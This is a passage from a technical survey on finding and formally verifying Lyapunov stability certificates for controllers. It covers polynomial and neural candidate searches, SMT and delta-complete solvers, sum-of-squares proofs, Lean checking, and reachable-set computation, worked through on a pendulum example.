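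The argument is awkward to automate because a program must identify the invariant set. Liu and Fitzsimmons replace that step with a test on repeated time derivatives of V. If every state other than the target has at least one non-zero derivative, no trajectory can stay where V' = 0 except at the target. For x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁³ − x₂³ and V = x₁⁴ + 2x₂², the first derivative is −4x₂⁴, which vanishes on the line x₂ = 0. The second, third and fourth derivatives also vanish there, but the fifth equals −96x₁¹², which is non-zero except at the origin. A solver for polynomial inequalities can check this kind of condition.

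### Templates and counterexamples

Linearisation is inconclusive when the linearised system has an eigenvalue with zero real part, and it may give too small a region when the nonlinear terms are strong. The usual next step is to choose a template for V, which fixes its terms but leaves the coefficients free, and search for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. At any given state, V and V' are linear in the coefficients, so each sampled state adds two linear inequalities, and a linear program can find coefficients that satisfy them all.

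The conditions can fail between sampled states, so the search needs a verifier. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the verifier looks for a state that violates the conditions, often with an SMT solver, and returns it to the search. Suppose the search proposes θ² + ω² for the pendulum. Its derivative is −2ρθω − 2ω², which violates the conditions at θ = 1, ω = −0.05, where it equals 0.011. For the template aθ² + bθω + ω², this state adds the requirement 0.1a + 1.106b > 0.111, which rules out the proposal and favours larger b. The certificate found earlier, with a = 1.5 and b = 1, satisfies it easily. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

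For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programming can replace the samples. It searches for coefficients that make both V and −V' sums of squares, so the conditions hold everywhere, up to the numerical solver's rounding errors.

Some systems need exact coefficients, and numerical updates have little chance of landing on them. Liu and Fitzsimmons give the example

x₁' = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂,  x₂' = −x₂³ − x₁⁶.

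For the template V = c₀x₁² + c₁x₂² + c₂x₁x₂, the derivative V' contains (2c₀ − 2c₁)x₁⁶x₂ and −c₂x₁⁷, both of odd total degree seven. Far from the origin, these terms outweigh all the others in some direction, so V' can stay negative only if both vanish, which requires c₀ = c₁ and c₂ = 0. A gradient method that makes c₀ and c₁ equal to only four digits fails because the x₁⁶x₂ term remains. The remedy is to apply such rules symbolically before any solver starts, which leaves one free coefficient here.

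### Systems with no polynomial certificate

Polynomial templates can also fail because no polynomial works, whatever its degree. The standard example, which Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published in 2011, is

x' = −x + xy,  y' = −y.

Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) recount in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* that the function log(1 + x²) + y² proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), a doctoral thesis, compares the values of V at two points on a trajectory to show why no polynomial V can prove this. The trajectory starts at x = 1 and a large y = h. While y is above 1, x grows, and when y has dropped to 1, x has reached e^(h−1)/h, which is about 8.9 million for h = 20. A Lyapunov function must be lower at the second point than at the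 first. But a polynomial's value grows only as a power of h at the first point and exponentially with h at the second, so for large enough h it is higher at the second point.

This obstacle is less of a problem for a controller because it arises far from the origin. The linearisation at the origin is stable, and even x² + y² is a Lyapunov function on any disc of radius less than 1 centred at the origin, since its derivative is −2x²(1 − y) − 2y². *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* reports a theorem by Peet that every locally exponentially stable polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on a bounded region. A polynomial closed loop with a stable linearisation therefore avoids the obstacle if the claim is confined to a bounded set, though the Lyapunov function may have a high degree.

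When the linearisation is not stable enough for Peet's theorem, polynomials can fail even near the target. Ahmadi and El Khadir constructed a planar system of degree seven, with rational coefficients, that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the origin. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler one in which every term is cubic. In polar coordinates r and φ it is

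r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2φ),  φ' = r².

The state circles the origin, moving outward in some directions and inward in others, and ends each lap closer to the origin than it began. The function r² exp(−5 sin 2φ) cancels this oscillation exactly and decreases at the relative rate 2r². Its weight on r² varies with direction by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

A homogeneous polynomial of degree 2N, meaning one whose terms all have that degree, cannot compensate in the same way. Let g be its logarithmic slope on the unit circle, divided by 2N. The condition on the derivative becomes w = 1 − 5 cos 2φ − g ≥ 0. Since cos 2φ and g both average to zero, w averages 1, and a non-negative function with average 1 has no Fourier coefficient larger than 1 in size. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the second coefficient of g is smaller than 1 in size for every N. The second coefficients of w and g would have to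 add up to −5/2, which is impossible because their sum is smaller than 2 in size. A further step extends the result to every function with a convergent power series at the origin. They also formalised the main result in the proof assistant Lean.

The system does have a rational certificate (a ratio of polynomials), and Ahmadi and El Khadir proved that every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has one. A template that permits division can therefore certify strictly more systems than one that does not.

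### Neural candidates and searches for formulas

When the terms V should contain are unknown, V can be a neural network flexible enough to approximate any of them. Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains the network together with the controller to reduce a "Lyapunov risk", which measures how much the Lyapunov conditions are violated at sampled states, while a falsifier searches the whole region for violations. A low risk does not prove that the conditions hold throughout the region, so the network must still pass a verifier.

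A trained network may also be more than the problem needs. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, searched for contraction metrics, which certify that neighbouring trajectories converge toward each other. A constant metric, the counterpart of a quadratic V, was sufficient for the polynomial test system and for the smallest region of a physical swing model. It therefore makes sense to try the Lyapunov equation first.

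Searching for V as a formula keeps the flexibility and gives the verifier a short expression to check. *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Feng, Zou and Shi, 2024) trains a network, then fits a formula to it, and reports valid functions for systems with two to six states. *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) drops the network certificate and trains a transformer, starting from random weights, to write candidate formulas term by term. A falsifier uses numerical optimisation to look for states where a candidate violates the conditions, and the result becomes the candidate's score. The transformer is trained with a risk-seeking policy gradient, which learns only from the best-scoring candidates in each batch because the goal is to find one valid formula, not to raise the average score. A formal tool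 checks the final candidate.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to ten states, including non-polynomial ones. The method found Lyapunov functions new to the control literature, including one for a power-grid model with losses. These are local certificates, so the largest usable sublevel set still has to be worked out for each.

*A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (Mitrai and Tang, 2026) replaces the learned generator with exhaustive search. It represents V as an expression tree of fixed depth. Binary variables select the operator, variable or constant at each node, and constraints require V to be positive and decreasing at points along simulated trajectories. A branch-and-bound solver splits the set of possible trees and discards parts that cannot contain a solution. Each time it reaches a complete formula, the program minimises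 V and maximises V' over the whole region. The search can stop if both results have the right sign; otherwise it continues.

The main example is x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂³. For trees of depth one and two, the solver proved within seconds that no formula of that depth fits the data. At depth three, with 1,697 variables, 66 of them binary, it found 2x₁² + 8x₂² after 45 seconds. The amount of data affects both solving time and correctness. With five points on a trajectory, the search took 0.1 seconds and returned an invalid function. It found the valid function x₁² + 4x₂² in 2 seconds with 20 points and in 206 seconds with 100. The two case studies have only two states each, so the results are limited evidence about larger systems.

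One run, which minimised the size of the tree, returned x₁² + 3.97x₂². The true coefficient is 4, and no other value will do. With a coefficient k the derivative is

V' = −2x₁² + (8 − 2k)x₁x₂ − 2kx₂⁴,

and unless the middle term vanishes it outweighs the last one close to the origin. For k = 3.97 the violation occurs only where |x₂| is below 0.0075, and V' never exceeds about 6 × 10⁻⁹. An optimiser that treats anything under one millionth as zero would accept this function. Sampling would almost certainly miss the fault too.

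Mitrai and Tang's check has a second gap. It requires only V ≥ 0 and V' ≤ 0, and these conditions don't prove asymptotic stability without strict inequalities or a LaSalle argument.

### How often the searches succeed

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, compared their method with six earlier ones on 709 systems, giving each method 300 seconds per system on the same machine. Of these systems, 600 were computer-generated, with two to five equations, and 109 came from published control examples. Their method divides the work as the controller searches described earlier do. A small language model proposes up to 50 sets of terms, a convex program fits the coefficients at sampled states, and a local search adds, removes or swaps terms if no candidate passes. The table gives the share of systems for which each method's candidate passed the common checks.

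| Method | Type | Generated systems | Published systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLyM | language model, fitted coefficients | 54% | 84% |
| SOSTOOLS | sum of squares | 29% | 62% |
| Symbolic transformer | writes whole formulas | 24% | 38% |
| findlyap | sum of squares | 15% | 47% |
| ANLC | neural network | 13% | 58% |
| Fossil | neural network | 12% | 46% |
| LyZNet | neural network | 5% | 40% |

This comparison understates the strength of sum of squares, because SOSTOOLS cannot handle the 200 generated systems that are not polynomial. On the other 400, it solved 44% and SLyM solved 55%. SLyM also had an advantage on the generated systems because its training data came partly from the same generators, and the timing excluded its 7.4 hours of training on one graphics card. The published systems are a fairer test, since they were excluded from the training data. Some certificates were accepted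 based on dense sampling and numerical falsification rather than formal proof, so the percentages count plausible certificates and are most useful for ranking the methods.

The transformer in the table comes from Alfarano, Charton and Hayat's *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024), which treats finding a Lyapunov function as translating a system into a formula. The model must generate both the terms and their coefficients. Its success has been modest, but it recovered a known non-polynomial certificate for the 2011 system that has no polynomial one.

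No amount of time would bring these rates to 100% for every class of system. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) prove in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that, in every sufficiently high dimension and for every odd degree from three up, no algorithm can decide whether a homogeneous polynomial system is globally asymptotically stable. The theorem, which they formalised in Lean, settles a version of a question that Vladimir Arnold posed in the 1970s. A stable homogeneous system has a rational certificate, so a program that tries every degree in turn will eventually find it, but the program may run forever on an unstable system.

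After a failed search, showing that the target is not globally stable therefore requires a separate proof. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025) give a simple one. If V' ≤ 0 everywhere and V is lower at some state z than at the target, the trajectory from z can never reach the target, because V would have to rise. For the frictionless pendulum with the motor off, V = ω²/2 + cos θ − 1 has derivative zero. V is 0 at upright and −2 when the pendulum hangs straight down, so the upright position cannot attract every state. Liu and Fitzsimmons used a solver-based version of this test to disprove global stability for randomly generated systems with up to ten state variables.

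## Checking an inequality at every state

A search for a certificate ends with a candidate, and the candidate proves nothing until its inequalities hold at every state in the region. Checkers usually turn an inequality round and ask whether any state violates it. The torque-limited pendulum from the previous section leaves one such question open. With V = 1.5θ² + θω + ω², the set V ≤ 1.43 is a proven region of attraction, and V ≤ 2.8 is one too if V' stays negative where the motor is at its limit. Where 2θ + ω ≥ 2 the torque is −2, so the question is whether any θ and ω satisfy all of

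1.5θ² + θω + ω² ≤ 2.8,  2θ + ω ≥ 2,  (3θ + ω)ω + (θ + 2ω)(sin θ − 2) ≥ 0.

The case at the opposite limit follows by symmetry, so if no state violates the inequality, the proof covers the larger region. SMT solvers check directly whether a violating state exists. Sum-of-squares programs give a short algebraic proof when all the functions involved are polynomial, and proof assistants check a proof that has already been found.

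### Exact answers for polynomials

An SMT solver returns "sat" if some state satisfies the formula and "unsat" if none does. For formulas built from polynomials over the real numbers, Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can always decide which answer is correct. However, the general procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even when every term is linear (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012, *δ-Decidability over the Reals*).

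Exact solving works well on small problems. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) uses the solver Z3 as the verifier in counterexample-guided synthesis, on models with up to ten states. Z3 does not round. It represents √2, for instance, by the polynomial x² − 2 and two fractions that have only that root between them. Candidates like x₁² + 3.97x₂² from the previous section fail only very close to the origin, but an exact solver can still return a violating state such as x₁ = 0.000075, x₂ = 0.005.

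To prove a claim with a solver, one enters its negation and needs "unsat" back, which means that no counterexample exists. The verifier built by Ahmed and colleagues checks Lyapunov conditions this way. Entering the claim itself tests only whether it holds for some value. When they introduce Z3, they enter the true claim "x ≥ 0 implies 3x + 1 > 0" and get "sat", but the false claim "x ≥ 0 implies 3x − 1 > 0" also gets "sat", because x = 1 satisfies it.

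### Sine, and answers up to a tolerance

Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. Sine is zero at every multiple of π, so formulas with sine can define the whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide every polynomial equation over whole numbers. Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti (2026) report in *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* that the problem is undecidable even with one variable. With the exponential function instead of sine, decidability depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory.

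Gao and colleagues get round this with two restrictions: every variable stays in a bounded interval, and the solver may be wrong by a small tolerance δ in one direction. The δ-weakening of a formula loosens each comparison by δ, so f ≤ 0 becomes f ≤ δ. A delta-complete solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "delta-sat": the δ-weakening has a solution.

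If both are true, it may return either. An "unsat" answer proves that the original formula has no solution, but a "delta-sat" answer leaves open whether it has one. The general problem becomes undecidable again if either the bounds or the tolerance is removed.

A small example shows why the relaxed problem is decidable. In the previous section, we wrote sin θ = (1 − ρ)θ and showed that V' is negative if ρ is small enough. On the ellipse V ≤ 1.43 the angle never exceeds 1.07, so it is enough to prove sin θ > 0.8θ for 0 < θ ≤ 1.07. Leaving out the angles below 0.1 for now, we ask whether any θ from 0.1 to 1.07 satisfies sin θ − 0.8θ ≤ 0, with δ = 0.016.

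The slope of sin θ − 0.8θ is at most 0.33 in absolute value on this interval. If the samples are 0.02 apart, every θ is within 0.01 of a sample, and the function changes by less than δ/4 over that distance. Each sample value is computed with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2, the true value there is below δ, and "delta-sat" is correct. If every computed value is at least δ/2, the true values at the samples are at least 3δ/8, so the function exceeds δ/8 everywhere, and "unsat" is correct. Here the smallest value is 0.0198, at θ = 0.1, so about 50 samples prove the inequality.

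This applies the decidability proof in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012), by the same three researchers, to one variable. Samples can serve as a proof here because the slope bound limits how much the function can change between them. But at 50 points per variable, a system with six state variables needs over 15 billion points. For bounded formulas with sine and exponentials, the relaxed problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

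### Branch and prune

Practical solvers such as dReal keep a list of boxes that might contain a violation and shrink them with interval arithmetic, rather than using a grid.

In the same example, suppose some θ between 0.1 and 1.07 violates the inequality, so that 0.8θ ≥ sin θ. Sine increases over this interval, so sin θ is at least sin 0.1 = 0.0998. Any violation therefore has θ ≥ 0.1248, and the solver can discard everything below that. Repeating the step from 0.1248 raises the lower end to 0.1556, then to 0.1937. After 15 passes it reaches 1.09, which is above the upper end, so no violation exists and the inequality holds throughout the interval.

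Pruning often stalls before a box is empty. The solver then splits the box along one variable and works on each half. If every box eventually becomes empty, the answer is "unsat". If a box narrower than a preset width survives pruning, the answer is "delta-sat". Gao and colleagues prove that this procedure is delta-complete for a suitable width exactly when pruning never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and never keeps a box that interval evaluation has ruled out. The "unsat" proof relies on pruning never discarding a true solution. For formulas that combine inequalities with "and" and "or", a separate logical solver tries the combinations and passes each one to this procedure.

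This method suits the pendulum's open question because the region is bounded and stays away from the equilibrium. Numerically, the last expression is at most −0.066 there. With δ = 0.01, even the weakened question has no solution, so a delta-complete solver must return "unsat", which proves that V ≤ 2.8 is a region of attraction. With δ = 0.1, the solver could return "delta-sat" even though the inequality is true.

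When the solver returns "delta-sat", the usual next step is to run it again with a smaller δ. For safety questions, Gao and colleagues argue that this answer is itself a useful warning, because a system that becomes unsafe under a perturbation of size δ is hardly safe in practice. Their argument does not hold for Lyapunov conditions, which come arbitrarily close to failing near the target even when the controller is good.

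### The area around the equilibrium

If the interval in the same example starts at θ = 0.001 instead of 0.1, pruning takes about 35 passes. If it starts at zero, the lower end never moves, because sin 0 is 0. Requiring θ > 0 does not help, since the weakened inequality sin θ − 0.8θ ≤ δ holds for every θ below about 5δ, a range that shrinks with δ but never disappears.

Every Lyapunov function causes this trouble near the target, because both V and V' are zero there. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives the same reason for expecting dReal to struggle in that area. *LyZNet* (2024), a tool for neural Lyapunov functions, avoids the resulting false counterexamples by analysing the area separately.

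Some proofs leave out a ball around the target. *LLM2Cert* (2026) lists an earlier dReal pendulum proof that covers only states at a distance between 0.4 and 4 from upright. Such a proof does not show convergence to the target. With this section's V, trajectories would end up in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball, which extends to a distance of 0.65 from the target.

The usual remedy is a linearisation argument inside the ball. Write the closed loop as x' = Ax + g(x), where g contains everything that is not linear, and take V = xᵀPx from the Lyapunov equation AᵀP + PA = −Q. Then

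V' = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀP g(x).

The first term is at most −λ|x|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Near the target, g is second order in x, so the other term is at most K|x|³ for some K, and V' is negative wherever 0 < |x| < λ/K. If Hᵢ bounds the norm of the second-derivative matrix of equation i on a ball of radius R, then K on that ball is the sum over i of Hᵢ times the length of row i of P.

For the pendulum, Q is the identity, so λ = 1. Only the equation for ω' is nonlinear, and its second derivative is −sin θ. On the ball of radius 0.8, this is at most 0.72 in absolute value, and the second row of P has length 1.118, so K is 0.80. Since λ/K = 1.25 exceeds the radius of 0.8, V' is negative throughout the ball except at the target. The torque there is at most 1.79, so the motor does not saturate. The solver therefore only has to check states outside the ball.

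If the outer certificate is a function other than xᵀPx, such as a neural network, the regions covered by the two arguments must also overlap. A trajectory may enter the excluded ball and leave it, so the ball has to fit inside a sublevel set of xᵀPx on which the inner argument holds. The ball's radius must therefore be at most R√(λ₁/λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. This bound is 0.49 for the pendulum.

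*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines dReal with this condition for neural controllers. Its inner step estimates the bounds Hᵢ from sampled states, which does not prove them, and only inside the excluded ball, although the sublevel set that traps the trajectories extends beyond it. Interval arithmetic over the larger region would close both gaps. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) joins the two parts with sublevel sets instead of a ball, using a solver to check that a low sublevel set of the neural function lies inside the proven ellipse.

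The check can also be done without the excluded ball. g(x) is the average of the Jacobian Dg along the straight line from the target to x, multiplied by x, so it is enough to show that the norm of 2P·Dg(x) is below λ on a region that contains these lines. At the target Dg is zero, so the condition holds there with a margin of λ, and an interval solver can check a box that includes the target. For the pendulum the condition is 2.236(1 − cos θ) < 1, which holds for |θ| < 0.98. Several of the earlier dReal proofs that *LLM2Cert* lists include a Jacobian-based check of this kind.

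### Tighter bounds on the sine

A good polynomial bound can remove the difficulty entirely. For positive θ, sin θ is at least θ − θ³/6, so (sin θ)/θ is at least 1 − θ²/6, which falls to 0.809 at θ = 1.07. This proves sin θ > 0.8θ for 0 < θ ≤ 1.07. For a controller with a few sines, such bounds are worth trying by hand before starting dReal, because they leave a polynomial problem for an exact solver.

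Gallego-Hernández and colleagues automate the idea inside the solver Yices2. Their program replaces each sine or exponential with a new variable, which leaves a polynomial formula that an exact procedure can handle. When the procedure proposes values, interval arithmetic checks them against the true function. If the values do not match, the program adds polynomial bounds that exclude them (Taylor polynomials for sine) and tries again. Every solution of the original formula also solves the polynomial one, so an "unsat" result still proves that the original formula has no solution. The tolerance applies only to constraints that contain a sine or exponential.

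With a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula and δ = 0.001, the new solver proved 954 of 2,512 benchmark formulas "unsat", and dReal proved 643. The new solver proved 226 formulas "unsat" that dReal had left at "delta-sat", and the reverse happened nine times. Reducing dReal's tolerance to 10⁻⁹ hardly changed its results. The benchmarks are general formulas, not stability proofs, but the results suggest trying another solver when dReal returns "delta-sat" before giving up on a certificate. A proof with the new solver may still need a separate argument near the target, because the solver's sine bounds are most accurate at odd multiples of π/2 and leave a small gap at zero.

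Bound propagation, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN from the first section, tightens the bounds in another way. Plain interval arithmetic bounds sin θ and 0.8θ separately, as if the two angles could differ. Bound propagation instead replaces the sine with a straight line below it and subtracts 0.8θ from that line. Between 0.1 and 1.07 the sine curve bends downwards, so the line joining its endpoints lies below it. Subtracting 0.8θ leaves 0.0198 at one end and 0.0212 at the other. Both are positive, so a single box is enough, whereas pruning took 15 passes. If the box starts at zero, the lower bound is zero there, so the area around the target remains a special case.

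Branch and bound is the natural choice when the controller or the certificate contains a neural network. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses it on a GPU to check its conditions. GPU verifiers usually compute in ordinary floating point without rounding outwards, so a result with a margin near the rounding error is worth checking again in interval arithmetic.

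### Sums of squares

For a polynomial closed loop with too many states for an exact solver, sum-of-squares programming is the standard choice. The following polynomial comes from Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020), in *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates*:

g = 4x₁⁴ + 4x₁³x₂ − 7x₁²x₂² − 2x₁x₂³ + 10x₂⁴.

Two of its terms have negative coefficients, so it is not obvious that g is never negative. Let v be the list of products (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²) and look for a symmetric matrix G with g = vᵀGv, called a Gram matrix. Matching coefficients fixes every entry except one, because x₁²x₂² is both the square of the middle product and the product of the outer two. With a for the free entry, the rows of G are

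(4, 2, a),  (2, −7 − 2a, −1),  (a, −1, 10).

If G has no negative eigenvalue, vᵀGv is a sum of squares. This is the case for every a between −6 and about −4.09. At a = −5, completing squares gives

g = 4(x₁² + ½x₁x₂ − (5/4)x₂²)² + 2(x₁x₂ + ¾x₂²)² + (21/8)x₂⁴,

which anyone can check by multiplying out. Finding a suitable G is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard numerical software solves.

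The method does not have to treat the equilibrium separately, because the polynomials are exactly zero there. To prove that V' < 0 everywhere else, one shows that −V' minus a small positive multiple of |x|² is a sum of squares. To prove V' ≤ 0 only on the set V ≤ c, one finds a sum of squares s such that −V' − s(c − V) is also a sum of squares. Inside the set, s(c − V) is nonnegative, so −V' is too.

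In general, v must contain every product of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree. For n states and a polynomial of degree 2d, the matrix has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows. Two states at degree 4 need 6 rows, ten states at degree 4 need 66, and ten states at degree 6 need 286, or 41,041 distinct entries. The controller affects the matrix size through the degree of the closed loop. With a quadratic V, a closed loop of degree 3 gives a V' of degree 4, and one of degree 5 gives a V' of degree 6.

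A failed search for a sum of squares does not show that the inequality is false. Hilbert proved that every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares only in one variable, at degree 2, or at degree 4 in two variables. Division is easier to handle, because multiplying the inequality by a positive denominator removes it. Devadze and colleagues do this for the discrete-time system in which the next x is y/(1 + x²) and the next y is x/(1 + y²). With V = x² + y², the decrease in V times (1 + x²)²(1 + y²)² is a polynomial with only even powers and positive coefficients. This polynomial is zero on the axes, so it proves stability but not convergence. The system does not converge from nonzero states on the axes, where it alternates between (x, 0) and (0, x).

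The numerical software works in floating point, so its G reproduces g only approximately. In the example this is harmless, because if the software returns a = −5.03, any nearby fraction also works. The procedure that Devadze and colleagues use creates this tolerance deliberately. It first subtracts a small multiple ε of all the squared products from the polynomial, then uses the software to find squares that sum to what is left. The sum is off by a remainder with tiny coefficients, which the ε terms subtracted earlier can absorb. For instance, adding 0.0005x₁⁴ and 0.0005x₁²x₂² to a remainder of 0.001x₁³x₂ gives exactly 0.0005(x₁² + x₁x₂)². If the remainder is too large, the program repeats the calculation with more digits. The result is an identity in fractions with no rounding error.

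The procedure is guaranteed to finish only if the solution remains valid under small changes. For x₁' = −x₁³ + x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − x₂, Devadze and colleagues obtain V = 1.115(x₁² + x₂²), with V' = −2.23(x₁⁴ + x₂²). As in the example with the coefficient 3.97, only one ratio of the coefficients in V works, here 1, so rounding must recover it exactly. Exact certificates also grow quickly. One for a three-state system, the largest in their paper, already contains a 21-digit integer.

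### Proof assistants

Devadze and colleagues then check their identities in the proof assistant Minlog. Lean, the most active proof assistant for this work today, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so a small program called the kernel can check a proof by checking its type. Users write proofs with commands called tactics, some of which automate much of the work. For example, *ring* proves algebraic identities and *linarith* proves linear inequalities. A bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

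A sum-of-squares certificate suits this arrangement. It is found by numerical optimisation, but a proof assistant can verify it by checking one algebraic identity and using the fact that squares are nonnegative. A dReal proof may consist of thousands of boxes, and a proof assistant would have to check the bounds on each. Qian and Platzer's Lean checker for reachability tools, described in the first section, has to check its certificates in the same step-by-step way.

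Lean's kernel does not check that a definition has the intended meaning. Stability means that for every ε there is a δ such that trajectories starting within δ of the target stay within ε of it. If someone mistakenly writes "for every δ there is an ε", Lean will still accept correct proofs about that definition, but an oscillator that always moves away from its resting point into a steady oscillation satisfies it. A person has to read the definitions, along with the closed-loop equations and the region.

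*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) describes an open library that supplies such definitions and the theorems that derive a property from a certificate. The library includes several versions of Lyapunov's theorem, LaSalle's principle, and the small-gain theorem, under which two systems in a feedback loop remain stable if each amplifies its input by at most a fixed factor and the product of the two factors is below 1.

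Their main stability theorem applies whether the target is a single state or a set K. It requires a continuous function V that is zero on K and positive elsewhere, never increases along trajectories, and has at least one closed and bounded sublevel set V ≤ c with c > 0. The proof doesn't use the continuity of trajectories, so the theorem also applies to systems that move in steps or jump. This generality is useful for searched controllers, which often switch between formulas or settle near the target instead of on it.

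Lyapunov's argument follows a trajectory for all time, so it needs a theorem that the solution of the differential equation exists for all time. Doll and Shames report that in July 2026 Lean's mathematical library still lacked such theorems, so a complete proof in Lean that an equilibrium of a differential equation is stable was not yet possible. Their own library takes the solution as given, and its worked examples are simple, such as x' = −rx.

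Earlier results exist in other proof assistants. In Coq, now called Rocq, Cohen and Rouhling proved LaSalle's principle in 2017, and Rouhling also verified a controller for the inverted pendulum. Jasim and Veres proved the small-gain theorem in Isabelle/HOL. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover with its own logic for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete steps, passes some of the arithmetic to external tools such as Mathematica, which its users must also trust. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) derives Lyapunov's conditions as proof rules in a logic of this kind. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which applies machine-checked proof to estimating models from data, cites two more control libraries in Lean.

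The main drawback of a proof assistant is the labour of writing each step in enough detail for the tactics to complete it. The result can also be hard for an engineer to read. *How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties* (Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues, 2024) addresses this second problem with a readable, machine-checked Lyapunov proof. For a single controller on a test bench, "unsat" from a solver plus a hand-written linearisation argument is usually enough. A proof assistant is worth the effort when other people must rely on the result without trusting the solver, or when a search will produce many controllers covered by the same theorem, because each new controller then needs only new proofs of its inequalities.

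## Computing the reachable set

Reachability analysis needs only the closed-loop equations, a set of starting states and a time horizon, so it is worth trying when the search for a Lyapunov or barrier function has failed. It also suits properties that involve a deadline or a moving obstacle. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes the main family of methods as an extension of numerical integration in which the solver propagates a set of states instead of a single state.

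### One step of the pendulum

The pendulum in the running example follows θ' = ω, ω' = sin θ + u, with u = −2θ − ω. Suppose the controller reads the state once and then holds its torque constant for 0.1 time units. The step starts with θ in [0.19, 0.21] and ω in [−0.01, 0.01]. The equations have no simple solution formula, so a tool proposes a box to contain every state reached during the step, then checks that it does.

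1. Guess a box that is somewhat larger than the starting one, say θ in [0.18, 0.22] and ω in [−0.05, 0.02].
2. Confirm it. The formula gives a torque between −0.43 and −0.37 on the starting box. As long as the state is in the guessed box, ω' therefore lies between sin 0.18 − 0.43 = −0.251 and sin 0.22 − 0.37 = −0.152. During the step ω stays in [−0.0351, 0.01], and θ stays in [0.185, 0.212]. Both ranges lie strictly inside the guess. To leave the guessed box, a trajectory would first have to reach its edge, and these bounds apply until then and keep it away from the edge. So no trajectory leaves.
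3. Bound the state at the end of the step. The slowest and fastest changes put the new ω between −0.0351 and −0.0052.
4. Start the next step from the resulting box, and repeat until the horizon.

If the check fails, the tool enlarges the guess or shortens the step. According to Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, JuliaReach first computes an approximate solution without any guarantee and derives a step length from it, then enlarges the error bound or shortens the step until the check succeeds.

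In this example, the computed range of ω widened from 0.020 to 0.030 in one time step. Repeating the calculation with the smaller box confirmed in step 2 reduces the width to 0.029, and further repetitions never reduce it below 0.028. The real trajectories end the time step with ω in a range only 0.020 wide.

### The dependency problem

The extra width comes from treating the torque as an interval of its own. A torque of −0.43 occurs only at θ = 0.21 and ω = 0.01, but the calculation also combines it with θ = 0.19 and ω = −0.01. Substituting the formula before computing any ranges removes these impossible combinations:

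new ω = 0.9ω + 0.1(sin θ − 2θ) + e,

where θ and ω are the starting values and e is the effect of gravity changing during the step. The confirmed box bounds e between −0.0002 and 0.00005. Since sin θ − 2θ decreases as θ grows, its range comes from the two ends of the interval. The new ω lies in [−0.0303, −0.0101], about 0.020 wide.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of an expression when a variable appears more than once, which is known as the dependency problem. For x in [1, 2], evaluating x − 0.5x term by term gives [1, 2] − [0.5, 1] = [0, 1.5]. Simplifying the expression to 0.5x first gives the exact range, [0.5, 1].

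Rewriting an expression can determine whether a proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example of a quantity that must never be positive. When the quantity is written as a sum of products, interval arithmetic gives the bound [−5.75, 1.5], which is inconclusive. Factoring out the common variable leaves the quantity's value unchanged at every point but tightens the bound to [−5, 0], which proves the condition.

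Most formulas cannot be simplified until each variable appears only once. A more general remedy is to give every uncertain quantity a symbol and carry the symbols through the calculation. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives the example of a symbol s that ranges over [−1, 1]. A program that keeps the symbol computes s − s as 0, while one that keeps only the range gets [−2, 2].

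### The wrapping effect

Enclosing a reachable set in a box can add unreachable states even when each step is computed exactly. If a square is turned by 45° and enclosed in an upright square, the new side is √2 times the old one. After eight turns, with a new enclosure each time, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 2⁴ = 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. Smaller turns make this worse, with sixteen turns of 22.5° widening the enclosure about 72 times and the factor approaching e^(2π), or about 535, as the turns shrink further. A shorter time step therefore doesn't eliminate this growth, known as the wrapping effect, although it does reduce other errors.

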